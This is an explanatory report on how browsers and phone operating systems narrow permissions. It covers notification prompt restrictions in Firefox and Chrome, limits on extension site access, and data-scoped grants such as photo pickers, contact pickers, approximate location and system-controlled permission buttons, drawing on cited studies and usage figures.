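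In that second study, people accepted about 1% of notification prompts and actively refused 48%. They were much more likely to accept a site's first prompt if it followed a click or key press. Existing Firefox users accepted 24% of those prompts and new users accepted 56%. Mozilla's explanation was that existing users usually already had the permissions they wanted. On Nightly, where the restriction was in force, people accepted 52% of first prompts.

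Someone who clicks "Tell me when my order ships" already wants notifications before the prompt appears, and sites that wait for such a click are probably better behaved in other ways, so these rates do not show that clicking makes people want notifications. The restriction worked by removing the requests that people were most likely to refuse. Mozilla did not report how many wanted permissions were also lost. Very few prompts in the ordinary version followed a click, so most sites had to change their code or lose the full prompt.

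The Mozilla developer johannh reported in *Default to "Never Allow" for notification permission prompt denials* that acceptance on Firefox Nightly fell from 52% for a site's first prompt to 14% after one refused or ignored prompt, and to less than 1% after ten. Firefox 70 therefore replaced "Not Now" with "Never", which stops the site from prompting again. Firefox 72 introduced the click requirement for everyone, so a request without a click now produces only a small icon in the address bar.

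Sites can easily satisfy the requirement. According to Harbach, Firefox accepts any interaction with the page in the previous five seconds, so a site could show its prompt when someone opens a menu or closes a cookie notice. *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024), the minutes of a discussion at W3C, the web's main standards body, records the view that such a requirement "isn't much of a filter". The discussion was about a competing Chrome proposal, whose supporters had a reason to stress this weakness. People can also click "Allow" without meaning to. In *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, 2020), a fast-clicking game tricked 86 of 120 players into turning on their webcams, and only eight of the 120 knew how to revoke a permission.

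### Chrome's quiet prompt

Google took a different approach in Chrome 80, described in Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (January 2020). Sites could still request permission at any time, but Chrome showed a less noticeable "quiet" prompt for some requests. On computers, this was a crossed-out bell in the address bar. On Android, it was a small bar that left the page usable, whereas the full prompt blocked the page until the person responded. People could open the quiet prompt to allow notifications.

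*“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes the design and its tests. In March 2020, notification requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome, and people allowed only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android.

In September 2019, the researchers had tried several quiet designs on small samples of Chrome beta users, who saw a quiet prompt for every notification request. With the two designs that Google later adopted, grant rates fell by 79% on computers and 89% on Android. Many people who would have accepted the full prompt did not accept the quiet one, so Google needed a way to choose when to use the quiet one.

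Chrome used the quiet prompt in three situations. First, people could turn it on for all sites in the settings. Second, Chrome turned it on for anyone who denied three notification requests in a row within 28 days, even on different sites. This applied to 28% of Android users and 14% of desktop users. Third, Chrome used it on a list of sites that people refused unusually often. To be listed, a site had to rank among the worst 5% of sites and have refusals make up more than 49% of its explicit answers, and it had to meet both conditions for some time. The list had about 500 sites for desktop, which produced only 3% of notification prompts, and about 2,000 for Android, which produced only 1%.

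On a listed site, Chrome still showed the full prompt to a random 30% of the people who would otherwise have seen a quiet one. Google used their answers to check whether the site had improved and could come off the list. Sites therefore had a reason to prompt fewer people, because a site that annoyed too many visitors could no longer show most of them the full prompt.

In March 2020, the researchers compared more than 40 million users, half of whom had this system and half of whom saw only full prompts. The table shows the average rates per user. In most of the remaining cases, people closed the prompt without choosing an answer.

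| Response | Desktop, full prompts only | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, full prompts only | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

Denials fell most on Android, where many people who would otherwise have had to tap "Block" to get back to the page could now ignore the request. They were spared a decision but didn't have to read anything more carefully.

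The effects were smaller in the March test than in the beta test. Bilogrevic and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between beta testers and ordinary users. A more likely explanation is that most people in the March test still saw full prompts, because neither they nor the sites they visited met the conditions for quiet ones.

The paper's figure of a less than 5% loss in grants is correct for the average user, but for the average site on Android, the grant rate fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of 9%. Both averages include the many people who never saw a quiet prompt, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

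### Predicting which prompts people will refuse

These first rules were crude. Once someone had denied three requests in a row, Chrome used the quiet prompt on every site, however useful the site's notifications might be. Google later replaced this rule with a machine-learning model, described in *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024). The model runs on the user's device and predicts whether they are very unlikely to grant a request. It also covers location requests.

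The model's main inputs are how often the person allowed, denied, dismissed or ignored full prompts over the previous 28 days, both overall and for the permission in question, and how many they saw. It also uses whether a click or key press came just before the request and whether the person is on a phone or a computer. Chrome uses the model only for people who have seen at least four full prompts in those 28 days.

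In June 2023, the model assessed 43% of notification prompts on computers and made 96% of those quiet. This was about four in ten of all prompts on computers, far more than the site list had covered. People allowed only 1% of the quiet requests, which Google reports as 99% precision.

This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because a wanted prompt that someone fails to notice counts as a correct prediction. In a survey that Chrome showed just after quiet prompts appeared, 51% of respondents said they had not noticed the request. A better guide is the standard Google set in training, that people who saw the full prompt should have granted no more than 5% of the requests the model selected. That would make the model right at least 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for a browser that hid every prompt, since desktop users had allowed only about 10% of notification requests in 2020.

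The survey collected 13,109 usable responses. Of the people asked about each point, 84% found Chrome's action at least moderately helpful and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. However, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request Chrome had just quieted, and only 40% chose a useful first step for doing so. The 25% may be too high, since only 1.3% of the people Chrome invited took the survey, and people don't always do what they say they will. But many respondents didn't know how to allow the request, so we can't conclude from the low grant rate that they didn't want to.

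Harbach and colleagues suspected that the label "Notifications blocked" sounded like a final decision and planned to change it to "Use notifications?".

Chrome's model resembles the phone classifier that Wijesekera and colleagues tested, but it only determines how visible a request is and doesn't grant permission. For someone who misses the icon, the result is the same as a refusal. Its mistakes usually matter less than the phone classifier's, because someone who misses a notification prompt may lose some useful messages but gives away no data.

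### Removing permission from sites people ignore

Quiet prompts don't affect notifications that people have already allowed. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would remove notification permission from sites that send many notifications to people who rarely engage with them. Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that people interact with less than 1% of all notifications. Chrome tells people when it removes a permission, and they can restore it or turn the feature off. Installed web apps are exempt.

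In Google's tests, total clicks on notifications barely changed, and sites that sent fewer notifications got more clicks. This suggests that people lost few notifications they would have clicked. But clicks are an imperfect measure of usefulness, because someone can read a weather warning and act on it without opening the site.

The automatic removal was in force by August 2026. That month, *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reported over 7 billion fewer notifications a day on Android that year. That figure covers several measures, so it doesn't show how much the automatic removal contributed, and it can't be converted to a percentage because no total is given. Another measure lets Android users unsubscribe from a site's notifications with one tap. According to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling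 annoying website notification spam* (2026), Google said this reduced notification volume by 30% on supported Pixel phones.

Google is also changing the full prompt on Android. In July 2026, *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced a less intrusive version for Chrome 155. Android Authority (2026) reports that people will be able to keep browsing while the prompt is on the screen, and that it will disappear if they ignore it. Digital Citizen's *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* reports that Google has tried a click requirement like Firefox's in a test version of Chrome for Android.

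### Buttons that the browser controls

A click on an ordinary web page is weak evidence that someone wants to grant a permission, because the site decides what the click appears to do. Google's solution is a permission button that the site places on its page but the browser controls. The W3C minutes describe safeguards against sites that disguise such a button or trick people into clicking it.

Google began testing a general version of the permission button in Chrome 126, according to *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element*. The version it released in Chrome 144 handles only location. *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element*, also from Google, explains that clicking the button gives a stronger sign of what the person wants and helps the site avoid a quiet prompt. For example, a shop can put the button beside its list of branches so that customers can share their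 location to find the nearest one.

The button also helps people who change their minds. Google's *Rethink web permissions* points out that people often refuse a prompt because they can't tell why the site needs the permission, and that Chrome then prevents further prompts. A button on the page lets them change their decision without searching the settings.

Clicking the button starts the permission request, but a site doesn't always need a new click to get the location. MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;*, a reference page for web developers, describes an experimental setting that retrieves the location as soon as the button appears if the person has already granted permission.

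Notifications have no button of this kind. Google originally proposed it for the camera, microphone and location, but in the released version only location has its own element. For notifications, Chrome still relies on quiet prompts and on removing permissions later.

### The cost to honest sites and the power of the browser maker

Honest sites can follow Firefox's rule fairly easily by adding a "Turn on notifications" button and showing the prompt when someone clicks it. Mozilla chose the rule partly because developers and users could understand it. Its *Upcoming notification permission changes in Firefox 72* (2019) offered advice on leading people to the prompt.

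Chrome's model is harder on honest sites because they can lose the full prompt as a result of how other sites behave. The version that Harbach and colleagues describe uses the person's past responses but not the site's record, so someone who has refused a string of news sites may get a quiet prompt from a messaging site whose alerts they want. In a small sample of 15 popular sites, the researchers found that even people who often refused requests elsewhere were more likely to allow requests from these sites. They were considering adding data about each site to the model.

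Even a site with a clear explanation of its request can confuse people if its developers don't know which prompt the browser will show. In 2020, several popular sites, including Twitter, gave instructions for turning on notifications that assumed the full prompt would appear.

These measures also give Google a great deal of power over other companies' sites. It sets the thresholds and decides which sites are disruptive. It also runs a service that delivers notifications, and limits disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute through it. In December 2022, it identified the 30 most disruptive sites on computers and the 30 most disruptive on phones, and revoked permissions that people had already granted them.

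There is a good case for some of this intervention. Chromium Blog's *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (2020) describes sites that withheld their content until visitors allowed notifications, and a permission obtained that way is weak evidence that the visitor wanted notifications. Google can also detect patterns across millions of users that no individual could see.

Google publishes how often people allow or refuse each site's notification requests, and developers can check whether their site is on the list of those that get quiet prompts. But Google keeps some of its defences against manipulation secret, and most of the evidence that the measures work comes from its own staff. Outsiders can't see how many people wanted a permission that Chrome hid or removed.

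## How do browsers limit which sites an extension can reach?

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as blocking advertisements or translating pages. A website's request for notifications or the camera applies only to that site, but an extension may be able to read and change pages on every site a person visits. Permission to do this on a given site is called a host permission. The developer lists the sites the extension needs in a file called the manifest, and one entry can cover the whole web.

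Chrome, Firefox and Safari all let people limit this access to certain sites or to a single visit. They differ most in the access an extension gets by default.

### What access to every page allows

An extension with access to all sites can read a bank statement, an email and anything the person types into a form. Mozilla tells Firefox users that the permission "Access your data for all websites" includes usernames and passwords. According to Mozilla's developer reference page *host_permissions*, the extension can also run its own code on each page and, with further permissions, read cookies and watch the browser's requests.

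Chrome's warning for the same access is "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". An extension developer complained in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016) that this warning covers stealing passwords, tracking people and inserting advertisements, as well as correcting someone's spelling. Because the warning describes what the extension could do, users can't rely on it to tell a spelling checker from an extension that steals passwords.

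An extension can also change after installation. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the company Infatica paid extension makers to quietly include its code, which let its clients hide their internet addresses behind other people's browsers. Infatica had access to more than 10 million browsers. Firefox prompts people again if an update needs more permissions, but an extension that can already reach every page may be able to start doing something new without them.

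Limits on access still help when an honest developer makes a mistake. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues explain in *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (2021) that Chrome's extension system was designed for well-meaning developers whose faulty code a hostile website might exploit. An attacker who does this gains less if the extension can reach only a few sites. The limits give less protection against a dishonest developer, who can request access to every site and hope that people accept.

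### How many extensions request every site?

The largest count comes from *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), which covers 101,414 extensions collected from Chrome's store in August and September 2022. Of these, 12,576 could run code on any page. Another 1,410 could not, but could read the contents of any request the browser sent. Together, the two groups make up about 14% of the extensions.

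The share is much higher among popular extensions. Kariryaa and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all sites. The five extensions chosen for their study (three ad blockers, the writing assistant Grammarly and the shopping extension Honey) all requested it in Chrome and Firefox, and the four available for Safari requested it there too. These counts come from different stores and years, but they suggest that the 14% figure understates how often people see this request.

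Some developers request more access than their extensions need. *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) found that almost half of the Chrome extensions it examined requested permissions they didn't use, usually one or two. That result is old and covers all kinds of permission, so it doesn't show how many extensions could work with access to fewer sites.

Less research has examined what people understand. Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 people online and gave them ten statements about what an extension might do, such as sending usernames and passwords to an outside server. An extension with access to all sites could do five of the ten things described. Participants knew little about what extensions could technically do. They said they were interested in learning more, but they trusted developers and did little to protect their data. They preferred warnings that made the access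 clear, though this doesn't establish that such warnings lead to better decisions.

### Access to one tab after a click

Many extensions have work to do only when someone asks for it. An extension that saves recipes, for example, has no use for a page until the person wants to keep it. Chrome's activeTab permission suits this kind of extension. Google describes how it works:

1. The developer requests activeTab instead of access to all sites. Chrome shows no warning for it at installation.
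2. The person opens a recipe and clicks the extension's button. A keyboard shortcut, an item in the right-click menu or a suggestion accepted in the address bar also works.
3. Chrome gives the extension access to that tab. The extension can read the page's address and title and, if it also has the "scripting" permission, run code that reads or changes the page.
4. Access continues if the person opens another page on the same site. It ends when they go to a different site or close the tab.

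Chrome doesn't store the access a user grants by clicking an extension, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, so the extension no longer has that access on the next visit. An attacker who takes over the extension has to wait for someone to click it, and then gets access only to the tab where they clicked.

activeTab is therefore a one-time grant without a prompt. The person makes the decision and starts the feature with the same click, which avoids the repeated dialogs that make one-time grants tiresome on phones. The click is also on the browser's own control, not the website's. But it shows only that the person wants the extension to run. Someone who clicks to save a recipe may not realise that the extension can read the rest of the page too.

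### Chrome's three settings

The developer decides whether to use activeTab. Since Chrome 70, people have also been able to restrict an extension that requested more. In the current menu, they right-click the extension's icon, open "This can read and change site data" and choose one of three settings, as Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026) explains. Google's *User controls for host permissions* gives the effect of each:

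- **On click:** The extension behaves as if it had activeTab, though only on sites that it requested.
- **On specific sites:** The extension runs automatically on the sites the person has chosen. On the other sites it requested, it needs a click.
- **On all sites:** The extension runs automatically on every site it requested.

The extension gets everything it requested at installation unless someone changes the setting. Google kept this default when it began testing a new extensions menu, which was meant to make the existing controls easier to find (Google, *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu*, 2024). In *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info* (2025), the developer woxxom objected that people almost never need to adjust site access and that the extra text made it harder to find an extension by name. The developer offered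 no data, but few phone owners checked their permissions either, so a control that people have to seek out will probably protect only a minority.

Restricting an extension can also break it without any visible sign. If the extension tries to run on a page it can't access, Chrome marks the extension's icon, and the user can click to allow it. But if it tries in the background to read a cookie from a site it can't access, the attempt fails and Chrome marks nothing, because no tab is involved.

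Google advises developers to avoid this by declaring some sites as optional and requesting access to them while the extension runs. Such a request must follow an action by the person, such as a click. With the new menu, an extension can also show an "Allow" message in the toolbar when the person has withheld access to a site. In Google's example, the message appears only on a shop's checkout page. Clicking "Allow" in the menu gives the extension persistent access to the site, so even a well-timed request can lead to access that lasts long after that moment. People can turn these messages off for an extension, and Google has warned that Chrome may limit excessive requests.

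### A price-comparison extension

Suppose an extension checks whether another shop sells a product for less. Its developer could request access to all sites, access to twenty named shops, or the activeTab permission. A person reads their email, looks at a kettle in Shop A and goes to the checkout in the same tab. They then look at the same kettle in Shop B and log in to their bank. Of the two shops, only Shop A is among the twenty named. If the extension uses activeTab, the person clicks it once, while viewing the kettle in Shop A.

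| Page | All sites | Twenty named shops | activeTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Can read the page | No access | No access |
| Kettle in Shop A | Can read the page | Can read the page | Can read the page after the click |
| Checkout in Shop A | Can read the page, including the address the person types | Same | Same, because the tab is still on Shop A's site |
| Kettle in Shop B | Can read the page | No access | No access without another click |
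| Bank | Can read the page | No access | No access |

Limiting the extension to named sites works best for someone who uses the same few shops, because it can point out a lower price automatically and never gets access to their email or bank. activeTab works in any shop, but only if the person remembers to click, which they may not do if they don't know the kettle is cheaper elsewhere. Both options let the extension read the checkout in Shop A, though activeTab access would end if Shop A sent its customers to another company's site to pay.

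In *how to ask user to grant permissions*, a question on Mozilla's support site, the developer of an extension that shows coupons for thousands of shops explained that it needed access to all websites. Listing every shop would narrow the request, but could make the warning look worse. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (2017), the developer of an extension that cleans up search links describes replacing a broad request with a list of the sites it needed. A test version of Firefox then warned users about three Yandex domains by name and "197 other domains", and one user responded with an angry review. The narrower request produced a longer and more alarming warning, which gives developers a reason to request access to all sites.

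Firefox now shows a count and a scrollable list of domains, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. This is easier to read, but few people are likely to check 200 domains one by one.

### Firefox tried withholding access

In 2022, Mozilla announced that Firefox would treat all site access as optional for extensions that used the Manifest V3 format. Mozilla's *Here's what's going on in the world of extensions* explained that people could give such an extension lasting access to a site or decide at each visit. At first, the installation prompt didn't mention the sites an extension requested.

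Many extensions therefore didn't work properly after installation, and people had little way of knowing why. In *[Blog post] Manifest V3 Updates*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, a developer complained that the only sign was a small blue dot on the extensions button. The developer also thought people couldn't tell whether clicking an extension in the menu would allow access once or from then on.

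Mozilla reversed this rule in June 2024 with Firefox 127. The installation prompt now includes the sites a Manifest V3 extension requests, and accepting it grants access to them. Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024) called the earlier rule a "major hurdle" for these extensions, citing feedback from users and developers. Users can still revoke the access later, which they can't do for sites granted to an older Manifest V2 extension at installation. When an update to a Manifest V3 extension requests new sites, Firefox doesn't show them to the user, which Mozilla's reference page lists as a known bug.

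### Safari's grants for a day

Apple's *Create web extensions for Safari* explains that an installed extension doesn't automatically get access to the sites listed in its manifest. When the user visits one of those sites, Safari puts a badge on the extension's button, and the user can click the button to choose whether to allow access.

According to Apple's *Managing Safari web extension permissions*, people on a Mac can allow a single use, allow access for the day, allow all websites or deny the request. Apple's *Adjusting website access permissions* lists three options for Safari app extensions, a separate type: access for 24 hours on the current website, always on that website, or always on all websites. People can later set each site to "Ask", "Allow" or "Deny".

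The one-day grant suits a task that takes longer than one visit. Someone comparing fridges over an afternoon can close a shop's page and return to it without another prompt, and the extension loses access the next day even if they forget to remove it. With activeTab in Chrome, they would have to click the extension again each time they returned. The one-day grant is also wider because, since Safari 17, access to a site applies in private browsing and in all of the person's profiles, such as separate ones for work and home.

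Safari's prompts have led some developers to push for the widest grant. The makers of Clay, an extension that shows information about people in the user's network, ask users to choose "Always Allow on Every Website", partly to prevent repeated prompts. Other developers object to the wording of Safari's alert, which mentions passwords, phone numbers and credit cards. In *Permissions exposure and message changes*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one reported that the alert appeared even after they had removed every permission except activeTab. The alert is accurate, since an extension can read whatever is on the page, but developers gain little from requesting less access if users see the same alert either way.

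### Functions that need continuous access

Some extensions need to run before the user clicks on them. Mozilla's guide gives the example of Gesturefy, which lets people control Firefox with mouse movements. It has to run on every page because it has no other way to follow the mouse.

Ad blockers have a similar problem because they need to act while a page is loading. If someone sets a blocker that inspects web requests to "on click" in Chrome, they have to click the extension and refresh the page before it can block anything. Mozilla acknowledged in 2022 that privacy and security extensions might need to affect all websites, and it was still considering how to handle them.

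One solution is to let the browser do the blocking. The extension supplies a list of rules, such as "block requests to this advertising company", and the browser applies them. Apple points out that content blockers of this kind need no information about which sites people visit. But in Apple's example, an extension that can block a distracting site without access to it still needs access to redirect the person to another page.

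In Manifest V3, Google replaced an older method of blocking requests with rules. Under the older method, the extension examined each request and decided whether to block it, so it could adapt to new cases but also saw where the person went. Mozilla kept both methods in Firefox. It accepted that extensions had used the older one to harm people, but argued that rules alone would weaken some privacy tools. The change was also controversial among developers, according to *I have no idea how to make it safer* by Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues. They interviewed 21 extension developers in 2024 and found that many recognised the risks of their extensions but lacked the knowledge or resources to reduce them.

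Browser makers have added rules on data handling for extensions that keep access to every page. Firefox requires new extensions to declare what data they collect or transmit and shows users this declaration at installation, according to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*. In July 2026, Google tightened its store's policy so that extensions may collect only the data they need, as Android Authority's *Google is finally banning Chrome extensions that let you jailbreak chatbots* (2026) reported. These rules depend on developers being honest and on reviewers catching those who are not.

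## Can a grant cover less data instead of less time?

Limiting a browser extension to one website restricts the data it can reach, however long the grant lasts. Phones can similarly limit an app to selected photos or contacts, or to a rough location instead of an exact one. This works well when a person can identify what the app needs, but badly when the app needs everything or needs data that doesn't exist yet.

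An app can copy data during a one-time grant and keep it after the grant expires, so limiting the data has a clear advantage over limiting the time. An app that received only two phone numbers can lose or sell only those two.

| Grant | What the app receives | What it doesn't receive | How the person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo picker (Android) | The chosen pictures | The rest of the library | Opens the picker again |
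| Selected photos (Android 14 and later, iOS) | The chosen pictures, shown in the app's own gallery | The rest of the library | Chooses again or changes the app's settings |
| Contact picker (Android 17) | Chosen details of chosen people | Other people, and other details of the same people | Opens the picker again |
| Approximate location (Android 12 and later, iOS 14 and later) | An area | The exact position | Turns precise location on in the app's settings |

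### Photos

Phones used to give apps all of a person's photos or none. *PhotoSafer* (2018) reported that 82% of 200 leading free Android apps could read every stored picture. The permission was for storage in general, so many owners probably didn't realise it covered their photos. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found that access to the photo library was the most common permission in iPhone apps, present in about 60% of them.

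Google introduced its photo picker with Android 13 in 2022. When someone wants to add a profile picture, the app opens the picker, the person taps a photo, and Android gives the app that photo. The app needs no permission because Android, not the app, displays the library.

Some apps have their own gallery screens, which do need permission. Since Android 14, the prompt for these apps has included an option to select photos and videos, alongside full access and refusal. Google's developer guide *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos* explains that access to the selected items eventually expires, but doesn't specify when. If the developer hasn't adapted the app to this option, access lasts only for the session, and the person has to choose the photos again next time. Apps that already had full access keep it when the phone is upgraded to Android 14, unless the owner changes it.

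An Android app can check whether it has access to all of a user's photos or only some. This lets it show a "choose more photos" button, but an app could also use it to repeatedly ask for the whole library. Chrome avoids the same problem by not telling websites whether a permission grant is one-time.

iPhone owners can allow selected photos, allow the full library or let an app only add pictures, and can review the choice in the settings, according to Android Ayuda's *How to limit an app's access to specific photos*. The add-only option suits a camera app that saves pictures but has no reason to look at old ones. Since Android 10, apps have been able to add pictures without any permission.

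### Contacts

The contact picker in Android 17, released in 2026, narrows a grant in two ways. The app requests specific details, such as phone numbers, and the person chooses whose details to share. If a taxi app offers to text a friend the arrival time, it can get the friend's number without their home address. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker* describes a mandatory notice that shows the person which details the app is requesting. By default, people can choose up to 50 contacts at a time, and no app can raise the limit above 100.

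The app's access to these details is temporary, and Android regularly deletes picker data that is more than 24 hours old. But in *Contact Picker*, Google advises developers to save the details immediately. Android's deletion doesn't remove the app's saved copy, so the picker protects users by limiting how much data the app receives.

iPhone apps could already let someone pick a contact without needing permission, as robingenz (2026), in *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor*, notes. Android Authority reported that Apple had also made a change similar to Google's new picker the year before Google was developing it.

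A narrow grant is useful only if it includes what the task requires, and Android's older contact picker often gave apps too little. According to robingenz, an app that asked for a contact received a name without a phone number or email address. Developers could get around this by asking for a single phone number instead of a person, but those who wanted the full entry had to request the whole address book.

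GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy, has a "Contact Scopes" feature that works with existing apps (Privacy Guides, *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature*, 2025). Owners therefore don't have to wait for developers to adopt a picker.

### Approximate location

In 2020, Apple's iOS 14 let people give individual apps only an approximate location, and Google added the same option in Android 12 in 2021. On an iPhone, the approximate area covers roughly 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), according to ExpressVPN's *What "Precise Location" on iPhone means*. Android Police's *How to give apps only your approximate location on Android 12* (2021) put Android's approximate area at about a city block, but Google describes a fixed grid with cells 2 km wide.

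How well a 2 km square hides someone depends on how many people live there. At 2,000 residents per square kilometre it contains 8,000 people, but at two per square kilometre it contains only eight, and one approximate location reading may be enough to identify a household. Google's *Redefining location privacy* acknowledges that a square could contain only a handful of users, so Android 17 uses larger areas where fewer people live.

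When an app can see only a large area, repeated readings can still reveal, for example, which town a person sleeps in and which they work in. *Nothing But Net* (2018) showed that even without location permission, an Android app could infer from Google Maps' network use whether a phone was moving and roughly what kind of place it was in.

*AndroCon* (2024) found that precise location access lets Android apps record partly processed GPS data as well as coordinates. The researchers used this data to map an indoor floor. Choosing approximate location withholds the partly processed data.

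There are few published figures on how many people choose approximate location or selected photos. The closest evidence is that while-in-use access was popular among PrivaDroid participants with Android 10, but that option limits when an app can read a location, not how precise the location is.

The prompt's design may affect whether people share their precise or approximate location. Berke and Johnson point out that Android shows the two options side by side, while iOS has a switch in the corner. Precise location is the default on the iPhone, so someone who overlooks the switch gives the app their exact position. Android's design makes the approximate option easier to find, but also easier to choose for an app that needs a precise location to work properly.

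Approximate location also depends on developers supporting it. Android Central's *What's the difference between precise and approximate location in Android 12?* says apps built for Android 12 or later must work with it. Even so, a 9to5Google opinion piece said almost none properly supported it, though this was the writer's impression, not a count.

Patrick (2020) explains in *Understanding approximate location permissions in iOS 14* that an iPhone app can detect which location accuracy it has been given. *Because we care* (2015) describes a different design for Firefox OS, Mozilla's phone system, which could shift the location an app received by 1 to 500 km without the app being able to detect it. An app can't pressure people over a restriction it can't detect, but it also can't warn them that its directions start in the wrong town.

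Gadget Hacks reports that Chrome for Android is adding the same approximate location option for websites, and that Google plans to let sites specify how accurate a location they need.

### When choosing a file is the grant

With a picker, choosing the photo both completes the task and grants access, so the person never answers a separate permission question. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended this principle from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. They proposed "access control gadgets", buttons that an app places on its screen but the operating system draws and controls. Google later built similar buttons for websites.

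Their camera button works as follows:

1. The app reserves a space on its screen, and the system draws the button there.
2. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This prevents an app from slipping it under a finger that is about to tap something else.
3. The person taps the button, and the system confirms that the tap came from the screen and not from software.
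4. The system takes the photo and gives it to the app.

The app gets one picture and never controls the camera, so it can't wait and take another when the phone is pointing at something private. An ordinary one-time grant, by contrast, lets an app use the camera until the session ends.

To find out how many apps could work this way, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 and found 143 cases in which an app accessed a protected resource. In 62% of these, the app needed access only once or for a session, directly after the user did something. They judged that 91 of the apps never needed any other kind of access, and that only five would need permanent access if the others made some changes. These numbers may be a little optimistic because the researchers couldn't establish what the access was for in 20 of the 143 cases.

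They also surveyed 186 people using screenshots of existing apps. On average, most thought an app couldn't use a resource until they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it shouldn't be able to. Participants were less concerned about location than about the camera or text messages. In an earlier survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly believed apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. About four fifths of participants in both surveys were men. None of them used the new buttons, so the results show that the design fits what people already expect, but not that it reduces mistakes.

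The security analysis is also based on the design rather than on attacks against a working product. Roesner and colleagues calculated that their system would have prevented 36 of the 44 known Chrome flaws that involved access to users' resources, and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They acknowledged that a dishonest app could still trick people, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses.

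Android 17 includes a location button that closely resembles this design. A shop's app can put it beside "Find a store", and a tap gives the app the precise location for that session. Developers can change the colours and choose from a few fixed labels, such as "Use precise location", but can't remove the location icon. Google's *Request session-based location access with the location button* indicates that a person may still have to answer a dialog after tapping, although the button avoids the repeated prompts that come with "Only this time". On Android 16 and earlier, tapping the button opens the ordinary prompt.

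### Which permissions need a prompt at all?

Not every permission suits a picker or a button. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposes choosing a mechanism for each permission separately, with preference for the mechanisms that demand the least attention. It combines the permissions of several platforms into a list of 83 and assigns each one to a mechanism. One of these mechanisms, the "trusted interface", covers pickers, system buttons and screens where people review a change before it happens.

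| Mechanism, in order of preference | When to use it | Example | Share of the 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grant | The person can easily undo the action, or abuse would only be annoying | Vibrating the phone | 55% |
| Trusted interface | The person usually starts the action or can alter it | Choosing photos | 23% |
| Runtime prompt | The first two don't fit, and the person can answer at the time | Bluetooth pairing | 16% |
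| Install-time list | The app must be able to act later without waiting for an answer | Deleting messages from a stolen phone | 6% |

An automatic grant needs some way to trace abuse, such as a record of which app last changed the wallpaper. A user who dislikes the change can then undo it and remove the app.

Felt and colleagues checked their scheme against the 20 most popular free iPhone apps. The apps would have shown an average of 0.25 runtime prompts each, so most people would rarely have seen one. The researchers worked this out on paper and called for a proper test with users. The percentages are also shares of permission types, not of requests. Location and photos are only two of the 83 types but account for a large share of real prompts.

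The paper also advised platforms not to offer two mechanisms for the same permission. Developers often prefer to design their own screens or don't know that a system screen exists, so many will choose the broader permission even when a narrower mechanism would be enough.

### Google had to make developers switch

This warning proved correct for Android's photo picker. After 2022, most apps kept using the older file picker or their own galleries, which required access to all photos. Google extended the new picker to phones running versions as old as Android 4.4 and connected it to Google Photos, but many developers still didn't adopt it, according to Android Authority's *Google Play will force many apps to use Android’s Photo Picker*.

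Google then announced, in October 2023, that apps in its store would need a good reason to request access to all photos. The rule became mandatory for every developer on 28 May 2025. An app that needs only a profile picture or a photo of a cheque has to use a picker. Even the makers of Tor Browser, which exists to protect privacy, received a notice because their app listed the photo permissions. According to the Tor Project's *Photo and Video permissions declaration for Tor Browser for Android*, they had to remove the permissions, switch to a picker or justify keeping the permissions, or they would lose the ability to release updates.

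Some developers had reasonable objections. In October 2024, Google's picker had no search or sorting and no way to select an album, so switching made some apps worse. The slow uptake shows that developers don't always move to narrower access voluntarily, but not that most of them wanted the extra data.

Google gave developers much less time to adopt the contact picker and the location button voluntarily. It announced rules for both in April 2026, before it had released Android 17. The contacts rule was first due to take effect on 28 October 2026, but *Policy Deadlines* now gives 27 January 2027 for both. From then on, apps built for Android 17 will have to use the contact picker unless they need broader access, and the location button for one-time or infrequent requests for a precise location. Developers who want more will have to explain to Google why the narrower option isn't enough. Google's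 reviewers will therefore help decide how much an app may request, before any owner sees a prompt.

### Where choosing the data doesn't work

A backup app has to copy photos that the user hasn't taken yet, so the user can't select them in advance. Roesner and colleagues suggested letting people schedule such access, for example every 12 hours. A schedule would limit when the app reads the photo library, but the app would still read all of it.

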